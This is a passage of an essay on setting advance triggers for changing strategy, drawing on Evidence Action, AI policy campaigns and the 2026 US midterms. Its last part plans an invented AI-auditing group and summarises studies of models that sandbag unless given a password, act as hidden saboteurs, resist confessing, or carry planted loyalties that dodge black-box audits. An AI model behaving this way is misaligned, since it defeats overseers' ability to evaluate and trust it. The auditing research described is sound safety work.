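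According to Evidence Action's *Exited Programs*, the organization and its partners had agreed to keep testing the programme before deciding whether to expand it. The researchers had also registered an analysis plan. In WJCT's *Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money*, Karen Levy of Evidence Action described a general vow to test at every stage and shut down whatever had no impact, but she said this in early 2019, after the bad result was in. None of these accounts gives a number for how small an effect would be too small.

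The 2017 trial was the first at full scale, with loan offers to 158,155 households. *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) reports no effect on migration, calories, spending on food or income. The migration rate was about one percentage point higher in villages with the offer than in villages without it, with a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. Even the top of that range was far below the earlier effects, so nobody had to argue about whether the result was a near miss.

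Before the trial, GiveWell had recorded that it expected the programme to produce 80% of the extra migration seen in the best group of the 2014 trial. Afterwards it expected 40%. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explains that this halved its estimate of what a donation achieved, and the programme came off the list of top charities.

The programme may have fallen short because loan officers offered the money to people who were going anyway, because of the year's severe floods, or because it does not work at scale. Bryan and colleagues said that they had come up with all their explanations after the fact, that the evidence for them was weak, and that they had considered a great many. GiveWell then wrote down what each explanation would mean. The problem with loan officers might be fixable, floods would call for a permanently lower estimate because bad years come back,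 and a failure to work at scale would mean the programme was unlikely to work in future.

Evidence Action believed the first explanation, so it changed the programme and began a second large trial in 2018. In November it stopped raising money until the results came in. This is a good way to treat an excuse, because Evidence Action paid to test it instead of using it to justify spending more on the programme.

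In February 2019, Evidence Action heard allegations that its local partner had sought to bribe an official, and it ended the partnership. An investigation couldn't confirm any bribe, but the partner mostly refused to cooperate. Finding a new partner and rebuilding could have taken one to two years, according to Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*. The charity announced the closure in June without waiting for the second trial. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* says the loss of the partner "tipped the balance". The first trial had left the programme too weak to be worth rescuing, but Evidence Action probably wouldn't have closed it that June because of the trial alone.

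The second trial suggests that the excuse was partly right. A preliminary analysis by Mitchell and colleagues found that the 2018 offer raised migration by 12 percentage points in the districts of the original trials and not at all in the new ones. The lender judged its officers by the number of loans they made, and they seem to have put nearly twice as much effort into pursuing people who would have left anyway as people who needed the loan to go. So the programme could work, but only in some places and at less than half its original strength. GiveWell's revised guess of 40% now looks about right for the old districts and much too high for the new ones.

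### What to do when the count arrives

Evidence Action had months to think about its result. The fellowship's funder has a class of applicants waiting, so it should settle the order of work beforehand:

1. Before anyone sees the count, the five people whose credence matters each write down their current credence. They also reread the likelihoods in the plan, and this is their last chance to correct them.
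2. The survey firm sends the adjudicator the doubtful jobs without the total. The adjudicator rules on each one and then records whether the count met the trigger, missed it or can't be read.
3. The staff calculate the credence that the result prescribes. Each of the five then writes down a new credence, alone.
4. The planned response begins. Anyone who wants an exception has two weeks to submit written reasons, including what they expect to happen next if they are right, and by when.
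5. Someone outside the programme files the numbers, the ruling and the reasons with the deviation log.

The second step comes before anyone discusses closing the fellowship, because knowing the consequences affects how people read the evidence. Someone who has just heard that a colleague will lose their job is much more likely to count a six-month contract at a parliamentary library as a government job. Keeping the total from the adjudicator helps for the same reason.

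The third step shows whether the staff are behaving like hedgehogs. Suppose their median credence falls from 70% to 50%. They have moved 20 of the prescribed 42 points, a little less than Tetlock's foxes. To justify 50%, they would have to believe that a bad count has about a 26% chance even when there is a shortage, and not the 10% they wrote in the plan. They can check that against earlier classes. If those classes don't support the higher figure, the board should act on 28%. (The median is worth using because combining forecasts helped a lot in the 2022 tournament, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals were.)

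People will want to discuss why the count was low, and they should, but LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario in detail makes it seem more likely. Foxes are more prone to this than hedgehogs, and the probabilities they give the alternatives can add up to well over 100%. After an hour discussing hiring freezes, a weak class and a careless survey firm, the staff could find each explanation convincing and give no weight to the possibility that governments don't need the fellows. It helps to have everyone divide 100 points among the explanations, with "there is no shortage" on the list from the start.

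The plan also needs to say what happens if the count is inconclusive, for instance because the survey firm reached only 30 of the 50 fellows. Evidence Action has tended to treat an unclear result as a reason to stop. It dropped a nutrition programme in Kenya after problems with the trial made the results inconclusive, and it decided with its partners not to expand an HIV education programme in Botswana whose results were ambiguous. That is a sensible rule when deciding whether to expand a new programme. If an established programme would be hard to rebuild, the funder might pay for a better count before deciding whether to stop, but it should set a date after which it will treat a still-unclear result as a bad one.

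### A bad trigger or an unwelcome result

Staff who dislike a result will usually say that the trigger was badly designed, and occasionally they will be right. One way to check is to describe the supposed flaw to an outsider without revealing the count, and ask how far it would raise or lower the count. If the outsider thinks the flaw could add as many placements as it removes, it makes the count noisier but doesn't explain why it was low. The staff should also ask whether they would have raised the problem if the count had been 40 placements. The faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified pass this test because they made both high and low scores misleading.

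A hiring freeze is a more serious objection because it changes what the count means. Suppose that during a freeze the chance of a bad count is 50% if there is a lasting shortage and 80% if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 5/8 instead of 1/6, and 14 placements would lower the staff's credence in a lasting shortage only to 59%. That is above the switching threshold, so they should keep the fellowship. But the freeze has to be publicly documented, and the staff should consider whether it is itself evidence that the government has little demand for specialists.

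The argument that "fourteen is practically fifteen" is different, because the staff knew when they signed the plan that the count could fall just short. Fourteen and fifteen placements are nearly the same evidence, but any threshold treats some nearly identical results differently. If that bothers the staff, they can write a sliding scale into the next plan, such as a half-sized class for 12 to 17 placements.

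Even when the trigger was faulty, the claim it was meant to test still needs checking. The staff should find another source that they can read within weeks, such as the ministries' hiring records, and the adjudicator should agree to it before anyone reads it. Otherwise the fellowship will continue whenever a measure turns out to be faulty, which gives its director a reason to hope for faulty measures.

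### When to override a trigger

Overriding the plan can be right if the group has since learned something that would change the decision of someone with no stake in the outcome. After a bad count, the staff's credence is 28%. To bring it back above 40%, new evidence would only have to be more than about 1.7 times as likely with a shortage as without one. A few ministries announcing new AI units might be enough. Because such weak evidence can reverse the decision, and because staff who want to save a programme will search for it, the adjudicator should ask someone else to look equally hard for bad news, and then count everything from both searches.

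News about the alternative can also change the decision. If other donors have since given the technical research groups so much that further grants would do less good, the switching threshold may fall below 28%. If it does, the staff should keep the fellowship even though their claim has probably failed, but look for a third use for the money, since they would be continuing a programme they no longer believe in.

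Money already spent, embarrassment, and the class having already chosen its textbooks aren't reasons to override. If the board grants an exception, it can follow Evidence Action's example and use the exception to fund a test. The funder might run one small class, accept no new donations for the fellowship, and count placements after six months. The board shouldn't grant the director a second exception on the same grounds.

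Sometimes the group should change course even though no trigger has been met. Suppose 16 fellows have government jobs, but 12 of them work in a single unit that the new minister has promised to abolish. The count is above the threshold, but the claim it was meant to support now looks much weaker. Tetlock's results suggest that people are more likely to keep a failing strategy than to drop a good one too eagerly, so the board should make it easier to override the triggers to change course than to stay on it. Any board member could call an early review, while keeping a programme open after a bad result would require a written case and a vote.

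## What is different for campaign groups

The fellowship's funder can publish its trigger without much worry, because nobody is trying to make the fellows fail. A campaign group has opponents, members who joined because of its demands, and an issue that changes partly because of its campaign. It can still commit in advance, but it has to choose more carefully what to promise and what to publish.

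### Arguing in front of opponents

Another invented group campaigns for a US law that would require developers to get a licence before training their largest AI models. On its website, it promises to drop this demand if Congress hasn't passed the law by the end of 2028. Its opponents now know how long they have to hold out, and a senator who might have offered a compromise in 2027 has a reason to wait. If the group had instead promised to drop the demand unless AI caused a serious accident by 2030, opponents would quote this at hearings as an admission that the danger might not exist. A research institute with the same trigger would risk some embarrassment, but few people would gain by stalling it.

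The group can remove most of its opponents' reward for stalling by choosing a response they would dislike just as much. For example, it could promise to move its money to state ballot measures if there is no federal law by the end of 2028. It could also keep the date sealed, though a campaign's funders tend to expect to know its plans. Being quoted can even help, because campaigners who want to restrict AI often hear that they would oppose it whatever happened, and a published condition for stopping is the best answer to that charge.

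A campaign group's members and donors can leave if it changes its position. Leading the Future is the largest network of AI super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how the network courted donors from both parties and then alienated some with partisan moves. One major Democratic donor regretted giving, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from the company's staff.

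MIRI tries to avoid this problem by keeping its identity small, so that its staff can drop a "stereotypical" MIRI belief that turns out to be wrong. But one reader of its 2024 announcement wondered whether people hired for technical work could switch to politics. A group with thousands of members will find changing course harder, and should probably tell people about its triggers when they join.

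The group also affects its own evidence. If it runs advertisements about AI accidents and then asks voters what worries them, it is partly measuring the effect of those advertisements. It can provoke its opponents too. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future underestimated how much money its arrival would bring into the campaign for AI safety. And if a new law prevents accidents, people may see the lack of accidents as a reason to repeal it.

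### Separate triggers for tactics, demand and closure

A campaign's tactics, its demand and its existence depend on different claims. Visits to legislators may be a waste of time even if licences are a good idea, and licences may be a bad idea even if AI is dangerous. Without separate triggers, a group can treat every defeat as a reason to try new slogans and never reconsider the demand. The licensing group might write:

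| What would change | Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tactics | Of 80 undecided legislators, members visit 40 chosen by lot. On 30 June 2027, the visited half has fewer than five more co-sponsors of the bill than the other half. | The group stops paying for visits and campaigns in the states. |
| Demand | Two years after developers have to report serious incidents, outside assessors have found none that a licence would have prevented. | The group drops licences and asks for stronger inspections. |
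| Existence | The law has been in force for three years, and government auditors have found no unlicensed training run in the last two. | The group closes within a year unless two thirds of its members vote for a new demand. |

Choosing which legislators to visit at random helps separate the effect of the visits from everything else that happens in Congress. Suppose 25% of legislators would co-sponsor the bill without a visit, and a visit raises that to 50%. The chance that the visited half leads by fewer than five co-sponsors is then about 9%, compared with about 88% if visits have no effect. This test gives much stronger evidence than most campaigns get, although legislators talk to one another, so some of the effect will reach the unvisited half.

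A group could also name a fallback demand. In its 2024 announcement, MIRI wrote that if there wasn't enough political will for a moratorium, the best aim would be an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI didn't say how to measure political will. A group demanding an international halt could promise to prioritize the off switch if, by the end of 2028, the American and Chinese governments haven't opened formal talks on limiting training.

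A campaign can also end because it is too late to succeed. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that some people in AI safety have given up hope of a political solution because AI might be able to train more powerful successors by itself as soon as the summer of 2027. The paper calls giving up premature. A campaign that believes in such a point of no return should describe it in advance, because its staff will judge it poorly during a week of alarming news.

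### Teles and Schmitt's case against fixed metrics

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, then at the Roosevelt Institute, would probably have disliked the table. In 2011 they argued in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that judging advocacy is a craft, and that the tools for evaluating clinics or job training are almost useless for it. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which both took many years, spent a great deal of money and built broad coalitions. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt wrote that the difference may have been mostly luck.

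They are just as wary of interim goals. A small law can let politicians feel that they have dealt with a problem, and an early victory can mobilize the opposition. Tactics also lose their effect, as phone calls to Congress did once every group organized them. Funders should therefore support a range of efforts, judge them together over a long period, and ask whether an organization can adapt rather than whether it is on schedule.

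Years without a victory can be weak evidence against a campaign. Suppose a well-prepared campaign wins only when a rare political opening comes, which has a 5% chance of happening each year, and a badly prepared campaign never wins. A well-prepared campaign then has a 60% chance of going ten years without a victory. A funder who was initially 70% confident that the campaign was well prepared should still be 58% confident after ten years without one.

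Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, three evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation, replied in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that advocates can set measurable goals. They ask each group they fund to state who will achieve what, how much of it, by when, and how anyone will know. Groups can amend their goals through a formal process. This is close to a trigger with a deviation log. But in their main example, a report on teachers, they counted press coverage and downloads, and took a speech by the education secretary as clear evidence of impact. This evidence shows that people noticed the report, but not that it changed policy.

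Teles and Schmitt object mainly to judging a campaign by whether it has won yet. A group can still test the assumptions behind its tactics, as another evaluator pointed out in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. It can also write down the kind of judgement that Teles and Schmitt recommend. For instance, a funder could ask twelve named congressional aides every year which groups they consult about AI, and review a group's grant if fewer than three mention that group.

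In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles said, "I'm not a complete measurement nihilist." Teles accepts measurement that helps a group improve, but worries that it turns into auditing once donors start looking at the results. Campaign groups therefore have a good reason to keep most tactical triggers private and publish the triggers about their demands.

### Beliefs that rarely change

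The political scientist Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework gives a reason to doubt that triggers about the demand would ever work. In the framework, officials, researchers and campaigners who share beliefs about a policy work together, often for a decade or more. Their beliefs form layers, starting with a deep core of general values, such as how much liberty to give up for safety. The policy core applies those values to one field, and might include the belief that governments must be able to stop dangerous AI projects. Secondary beliefs concern how well particular policies work, and people can at least in theory revise them as they learn, according to the glossary entry *secondary aspects*. Sabatier expected the core to change rarely, and mostly after an outside shock.

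Evidence on how rarely people change their core beliefs is limited. *Policy Change*, a review of research on 148 policy processes, found that scholars frequently reported several routes to a new policy and made little use of many of the advocacy coalition framework's concepts. Counting new policies doesn't show how often people change their beliefs, because an election can replace officials without anyone changing their views. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, calls most of the framework's hypotheses relatively trivial and says they fall short of empirical confirmation. The framework also risks circularity, since a researcher who sees someone give up a belief easily may conclude that it was secondary all along.

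MIRI's early reversal on whether to speed up AI shows that a group's core beliefs can change. But MIRI was tiny then, and Sabatier is probably right that larger coalitions rarely change theirs.

The licensing group can accept this and still have a useful trigger. Its members may never stop believing that governments must control AI, but their belief that licences are a good way to do it is secondary, and two years of incident reports could change it. For the core belief, the group could rely on its membership changing rather than on members changing their minds. It might set an end date, such as 2032, after which it closes unless enough people sign up again.

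### End conditions that campaigns have published

Many campaigners already state the conditions under which they would accept what they now oppose. MIRI wants a halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity's knowledge and justified confidence have "drastically changed", and until people can keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. An outsider could test part of the security condition by paying experts to try to steal a model, but nobody could say when knowledge had changed drastically. MIRI concedes in a footnote that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to go ahead. It mentions that Nate Soares suggests working on human brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead, partly because success there would be easier to recognize.

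The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Surveys could measure both conditions once someone had chosen the questions, which scientists to ask, and what percentages would be high enough. But the conditions are only a minimum, so a signatory could see both met and still support the ban without contradicting the statement.

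PauseAI wants its pause to last until people know how to build the most powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. That condition is about as hard to check as MIRI's. ControlAI, a campaign group that started in Britain, published a plan in 2024 whose first phase is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It is easy to check whether 20 years have passed, but that wouldn't show whether the technology has become safe.

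People who resist new rules have also published conditions, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep existing regulation until "we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers who want strong evidence before strict rules proposed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint for policy. Casper and colleagues reply that existing reports arguably meet these already. A condition has the same fault as MIRI's if one side can say it was met years ago and the other can say it never will be. Leading the Future doesn't seem to have published any condition under which it would accept state laws.

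A campaign for a ban could make "broad scientific consensus" much easier to check. It might require that 80% of 200 researchers, chosen at random from those who published at three named conferences, agree in two surveys a year apart that a specific method would keep superintelligence under control. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money, so the campaign might also require a majority of those who haven't to agree. It would then have to promise to stop asking for the ban if the surveys met these conditions. Some members would leave over that promise, and the campaign would do better to learn this before the first survey.

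### When a demand for evidence means delay

A promise to follow the evidence on AI may be used against whoever makes it. Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation have often called for more research in order to delay it. They print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess the source. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", one is from a 1990 paper that described climate science as too uncertain to justify drastic action, and one is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed an AI bill in California. The similarity between the quotations shows only that the argument can be abused, because someone opposing a law that really was unnecessary would write the same sentences.

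Their stronger point is that companies control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it makes labels more urgent. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures for AI, including registers of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

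They consider two objections, that the measures would burden developers and that they would lead to stricter rules later. They reply to the second that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded people, as evidence should. Their answer on cost is less complete. Registering a model may cost little, but an outside assessment takes staff, money and access to secrets. Large developers have promised such measures, but that doesn't show that a smaller developer could easily afford them.

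A campaign that asks for more evidence can say who must produce it and by when. "We need to know more before Congress acts" does neither, so it invites delay. A group campaigning for AI licensing could ask Congress to pass a licensing rule together with a requirement that developers report incidents from January 2028. The rule would take effect in 2030 unless outside assessors found that licences would have prevented none of the reported incidents. The group would then have said what would prove it wrong, and developers would gain nothing by withholding reports, because the rule would take effect anyway.

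Campaigners for a ban make a similar demand themselves. A determined opponent of AI can always say that scientists don't agree yet, just as a tobacco company could. There may be a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, since nobody could undo a mistake with superintelligence. But that argument is about who should bear the risk, and a group that makes it still has to say what evidence would be enough.

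### The elections of November 2026

The US midterm elections gave both sides an obvious chance to commit in advance. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards and opposed Leading the Future. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan.

Before the vote, journalists reported plenty of aims and predictions. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described an industry effort to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in the last week, safety groups insisted AI was a big issue, while industry-backed groups answered that it wouldn't shift votes and that the safety side was preparing to take credit for other people's wins. But neither side seems to have said publicly which result would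 count against its own approach, though either may have told its donors. The closest thing was a set of three tests of AI's influence that a journalist published on the morning of the election, in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026).

Without such a criterion, each side could find something to like:

| Result | Who could claim it | Why it is weak evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
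| Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in June. | Leading the Future, which spent over $8.1 million against Bores | The winner, Micah Lasher, also wants strong regulation of AI companies. |
| Darline Graham, a Republican, lost the Senate race in South Carolina. | Public First, since groups linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham | Democrats won almost everywhere, and most Republicans whom either side backed in close races lost. |
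| Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. | Groups that want to restrict AI | The vote was about local building, not about testing or licensing models. |

Bores saw a benefit even in losing. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That may be true, but a win would also have drawn attention to the issue.

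Observers also disagreed about how much AI had affected the elections. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI hadn't decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The polls fit Hashim's view better, since fewer than 0.5% of voters in one national poll had called AI or data centres their most important issue. But an issue can matter to voters without being their top concern, and the Democrats' House campaign committee had mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races.

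A campaign group can easily choose a flattering measure of success after an election, as the cryptocurrency industry showed. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, put its success rate at roughly 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. If Fairshake's money had made no difference and its candidates had won half of the competitive races, its success rate would still have been about 90%.

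The AI networks barely tested whether their money could win a close general election. The Intercept found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Hashim writes that Leading the Future spent money on only one such race, in South Carolina. It also gave $200,000 to support a congressman who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, so even a win there would have been little evidence that it could achieve its original aim.

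A network could have committed in September to comparing its candidates with others of the same party in similar races. White's *Election results* tracks how the candidates did and could have supplied much of the data. But the comparison would have needed many races. If results in similar seats typically differ by four percentage points for other reasons, comparing ten races with spending to ten without would reveal only an effect of about 3.5 points or more. A network that wants to frighten legislators should also count the AI bills they introduce in 2027, as well as the seats they lose.

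The safety side can still make a commitment about these elections. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a strong law on the most powerful AI models in the first few months of 2027, partly because its members now fear the industry's money less. A group that agrees could promise that if no such bill has passed both houses by 30 June 2027, it will hold back its money for 2028 until an outsider has asked legislators why.

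## A complete example

When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AGI in 2025, a reader proposed that it return to a broader set of causes if annual AI investment fell below a certain dollar amount or if AI models failed to reach a certain benchmark by 2030. The reader hoped this would reassure people working on other problems that the change was reversible.

This is a good start for two sentences in a comment thread. It includes a date, a response, and two observations from outside the organization. But the reader wrote "X" in place of both the dollar figure and the benchmark, which are the hard parts to specify. 80,000 Hours was no more exact in its announcement, promising only "a reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach.

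The proposal also lacks estimates of how likely each observation would be if AGI were coming soon and if it weren't. Investment could fall because of a recession, or because training got cheaper, so a fall might be only weak evidence that AGI was further off. A missed benchmark might be stronger evidence, but the proposal includes the same response to both. Nobody has the job of ruling on a disputed score. If a missed benchmark is the only sign to appear, 80,000 Hours would wait until 2030 to act on it.

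### A group that builds auditing tools

The rest of this example is a full plan for an invented research group of 20 people. The group builds tools for auditing AI models, which means checking them for behaviour their developers missed or didn't disclose. It spends $6 million a year, including $4 million on the 12 people who build the tools.

Its crux is that outside auditors will be able to detect hidden goals in leading models by the end of 2028. If they won't, the group would do more good by working on control, meaning safeguards that limit the damage a model can do whatever its goals are. The staff guess that the auditing tools are worth 10 if the crux is true and 2 if it is false, and that control research is worth 6 either way. Switching would cost 1.2, mostly in slower work and broken contracts. The switching threshold is therefore

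(6 − 2 − 1.2) / ((10 − 6) + (6 − 2)) = 0.35

The staff's credence in the crux is 0.60. To bring it below 0.35, they need evidence at least 2.8 times as likely if the crux is false as if it is true.

### What blind exercises have found so far

In a blind auditing exercise, one team plants flaws in some models and another team looks for them without knowing which models are flawed. Results so far range from complete success to worse than guessing.

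*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that sandbag, meaning they hide their abilities by doing badly on purpose. Two of the five models did this unless the prompt contained a kind of password. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one of the two, accused all three honest models, and judged the other sandbagger to be the only model fit for release. They then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence that the first model they caught was sandbagging.

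The auditors found exactly half of the flawed models both times, so a trigger set at "fewer than half" would not have gone off. Yet they judged only one model in five correctly the first time and two in five the second. The group's measure therefore has to count false accusations too.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an auditor at Anthropic did much better, correctly telling three saboteurs from two harmless models within two hours. But the auditor worked for the company, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. An automated agent had gathered the evidence, and its own summaries and scores had pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

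The result depends heavily on how hard the flaws are to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models with planted behaviours, allowing it ten guesses per attempt. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 58% of attempts. Across all the tools, it averaged 22% on the hardest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from examples and then been trained especially strongly against confessing. Whoever chooses the flaws can therefore strongly influence the result, and a group that builds auditing tools would be tempted to choose easy ones.

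A planted flaw may also fail to take hold, and in that case auditors are not at fault for missing it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by setting criteria in advance for how clearly an AuditBench model had to show its behaviour, and they kept seven models.

The group can borrow the rest of its procedure from related fields. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the researchers set their judging rules before any run. Their AI auditor found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but it also reported many problems that a later check did not confirm. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes an exercise using research records. An impartial third team chose the projects, set the budgets and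 ruled on disputes.

The group settles on this rule. Auditors find a flaw if they give at least a 90% chance that the model is flawed and describe the flaw correctly. Each clean model that they think is more likely flawed than not cancels one find. The two cut-offs come from Taylor and colleagues. Leaving aside the descriptions, the rule would have scored past exercises like this:

| Exercise | Flawed models found | Clean models accused | Bad result? |
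| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor and colleagues, before auditors could train the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| The same, after they could | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58% of attempts | No clean models | No |
| The same, hardest models, average of all tools | 22% of attempts | No clean models | Yes |

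Two or three flawed models are too few for a decision about $3 million, so each of the group's exercises will have 12 flawed models and eight clean ones. Auditors who catch 60% of flaws on average would find fewer than six of the 12 about 16% of the time in one exercise, and 2.5% of the time in two exercises in a row. Auditors who catch 35% would find fewer than six in both exercises 62% of the time. These figures ignore false accusations. At the pace of the first round in Taylor and colleagues' exercise, four auditors would need a month to audit 20 models.

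The staff estimate a 15% chance of two bad exercises if the crux is true. That is well above 2.5% because auditors who fail in 2027 would still have a year to improve. If the crux is false, the staff estimate only a 50% chance, because auditors might find planted flaws and still miss goals that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find.

### What counts as losing access

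The group's other trigger is developers withdrawing the access that auditors need. The events of late 2026 show how much people could disagree about what that means.

In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo would send six people for four months and could publicly explain the limits on its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking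 Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation.

OpenAI had arguably withdrawn access if the baseline is what it promised, but arguably not if the baseline is a year earlier, when these teams weren't working inside the company under such a programme. Before the next dispute, the group needs a baseline that both sides accept.

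Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the field has no standard for a rigorous audit, and quotes an auditor who thinks access to people matters more than access to documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that would hold up against deception. These levels are a useful vocabulary, but a developer could stay at the same level while removing the one thing auditors relied on.

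In January 2027, the group therefore writes its own list of what outside auditors can do at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For each company, it records whether any auditor can question unreleased models, see earlier versions from training, train a copy, interview staff, and publish unfavourable findings. Access counts as lost if auditors can no longer do something on that list. The disputes of 2026 don't count toward the trigger, because the staff already knew about them when they chose 0.60.

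### What the two triggers would do together

Two bad exercises have a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. They would lower the odds from 1.5 to 0.45, and so the credence from 0.6 to 0.31. Any other result would raise the credence to 0.72. The staff think developers are 20% likely to withdraw access if the crux is true and 40% likely if it is false. A withdrawal alone would lower the credence to 0.43, which isn't enough to justify switching.

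If the triggers were independent, both together would give 0.18. But the auditors in the exercises will have only the access that developers currently allow, so a loss of access would make bad exercises more likely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only send a model prompts and read its answers failed to detect its planted loyalty when they didn't know whom it served, and rarely detected it even when they did.

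The staff therefore estimate that after two bad exercises, developers would withdraw access 40% of the time if the crux is true and 50% if it is false. The ratio is 0.8, so both triggers together give 0.26.

The same estimates mean that keeping access is mildly good news. After bad exercises it has a ratio of 0.6/0.5, which raises the credence from 0.31 back to the threshold. Staff who stopped at 0.31 would have counted only the bad half of the evidence. The four possible outcomes are:

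| Exercises | Access | Chance of this outcome | Credence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not both bad | Kept | 57% | 0.75 |
| Not both bad | Withdrawn | 14% | 0.58 |
| Both bad | Kept | 15% | 0.35 |
| Both bad | Withdrawn | 14% | 0.26 |

Only the last outcome clearly favours switching. The third supports switching and staying about equally, so a review makes sense there. The group makes switching the default because most of its staff build auditing tools and will argue for keeping them.

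The table also shows that the plan alone can't justify the exercises. Being able to switch in the last case is worth about 0.09, a little over 1% of the current strategy's value of 6.8. The exercises would take 1,280 hours of auditors' time, equal to roughly 6% of a year's work by the 12 toolmakers. They are probably worth running only because they also show which tools work.

### The one-page document

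| Commitment of 15 January 2027 | |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Outside auditors will be able to detect hidden goals in leading models by 31 December 2028. Median credence of five named staff: 0.60. Switching threshold: 0.35. |
| Exercise trigger | In each of two blind exercises, ending by 15 June and 15 November 2027, auditors find fewer than six of 12 flawed models. Each clean model they accuse cancels one find. |
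| Access trigger | At two quarterly checks in a row, the last on 15 December 2027, at least two of the three developers refuse every outside auditor something that they allowed on the January list. |
| If both happen | On 1 February 2028, $3 million of the $4 million for auditing tools moves to control research, along with nine of the 12 toolmakers. The other three maintain existing tools. |
| If only the exercises go badly | The same move happens on 1 March 2028, unless the adjudicator finds that at least three planted flaws didn't work, or that new auditors have found nine of 12 comparable flaws in another blind exercise. |
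| If only access goes | No toolmakers move. The group spends $200,000 on training three of them in control research, and signs no tool contract longer than six months. |
| Who runs the exercises | An outside referee chooses the mix of flaws and the team that plants them, checks that each flaw works, and recruits auditors from other organizations. |
| Adjudicator | A named professor of software testing with no ties to the group or the developers, for a fixed fee of $10,000. A named deputy takes over if the professor resigns. |
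| If evidence is missing | If the second exercise hasn't finished by 15 December 2027, the exercise trigger counts as met. If a developer won't answer an access check, it counts as refusing. |
| Review dates | 1 July 2027: the board reads the log. 31 December 2027: the adjudicator rules on both triggers. 30 June 2028: the board checks that the money and staff moved. 31 December 2028: the plan expires. |
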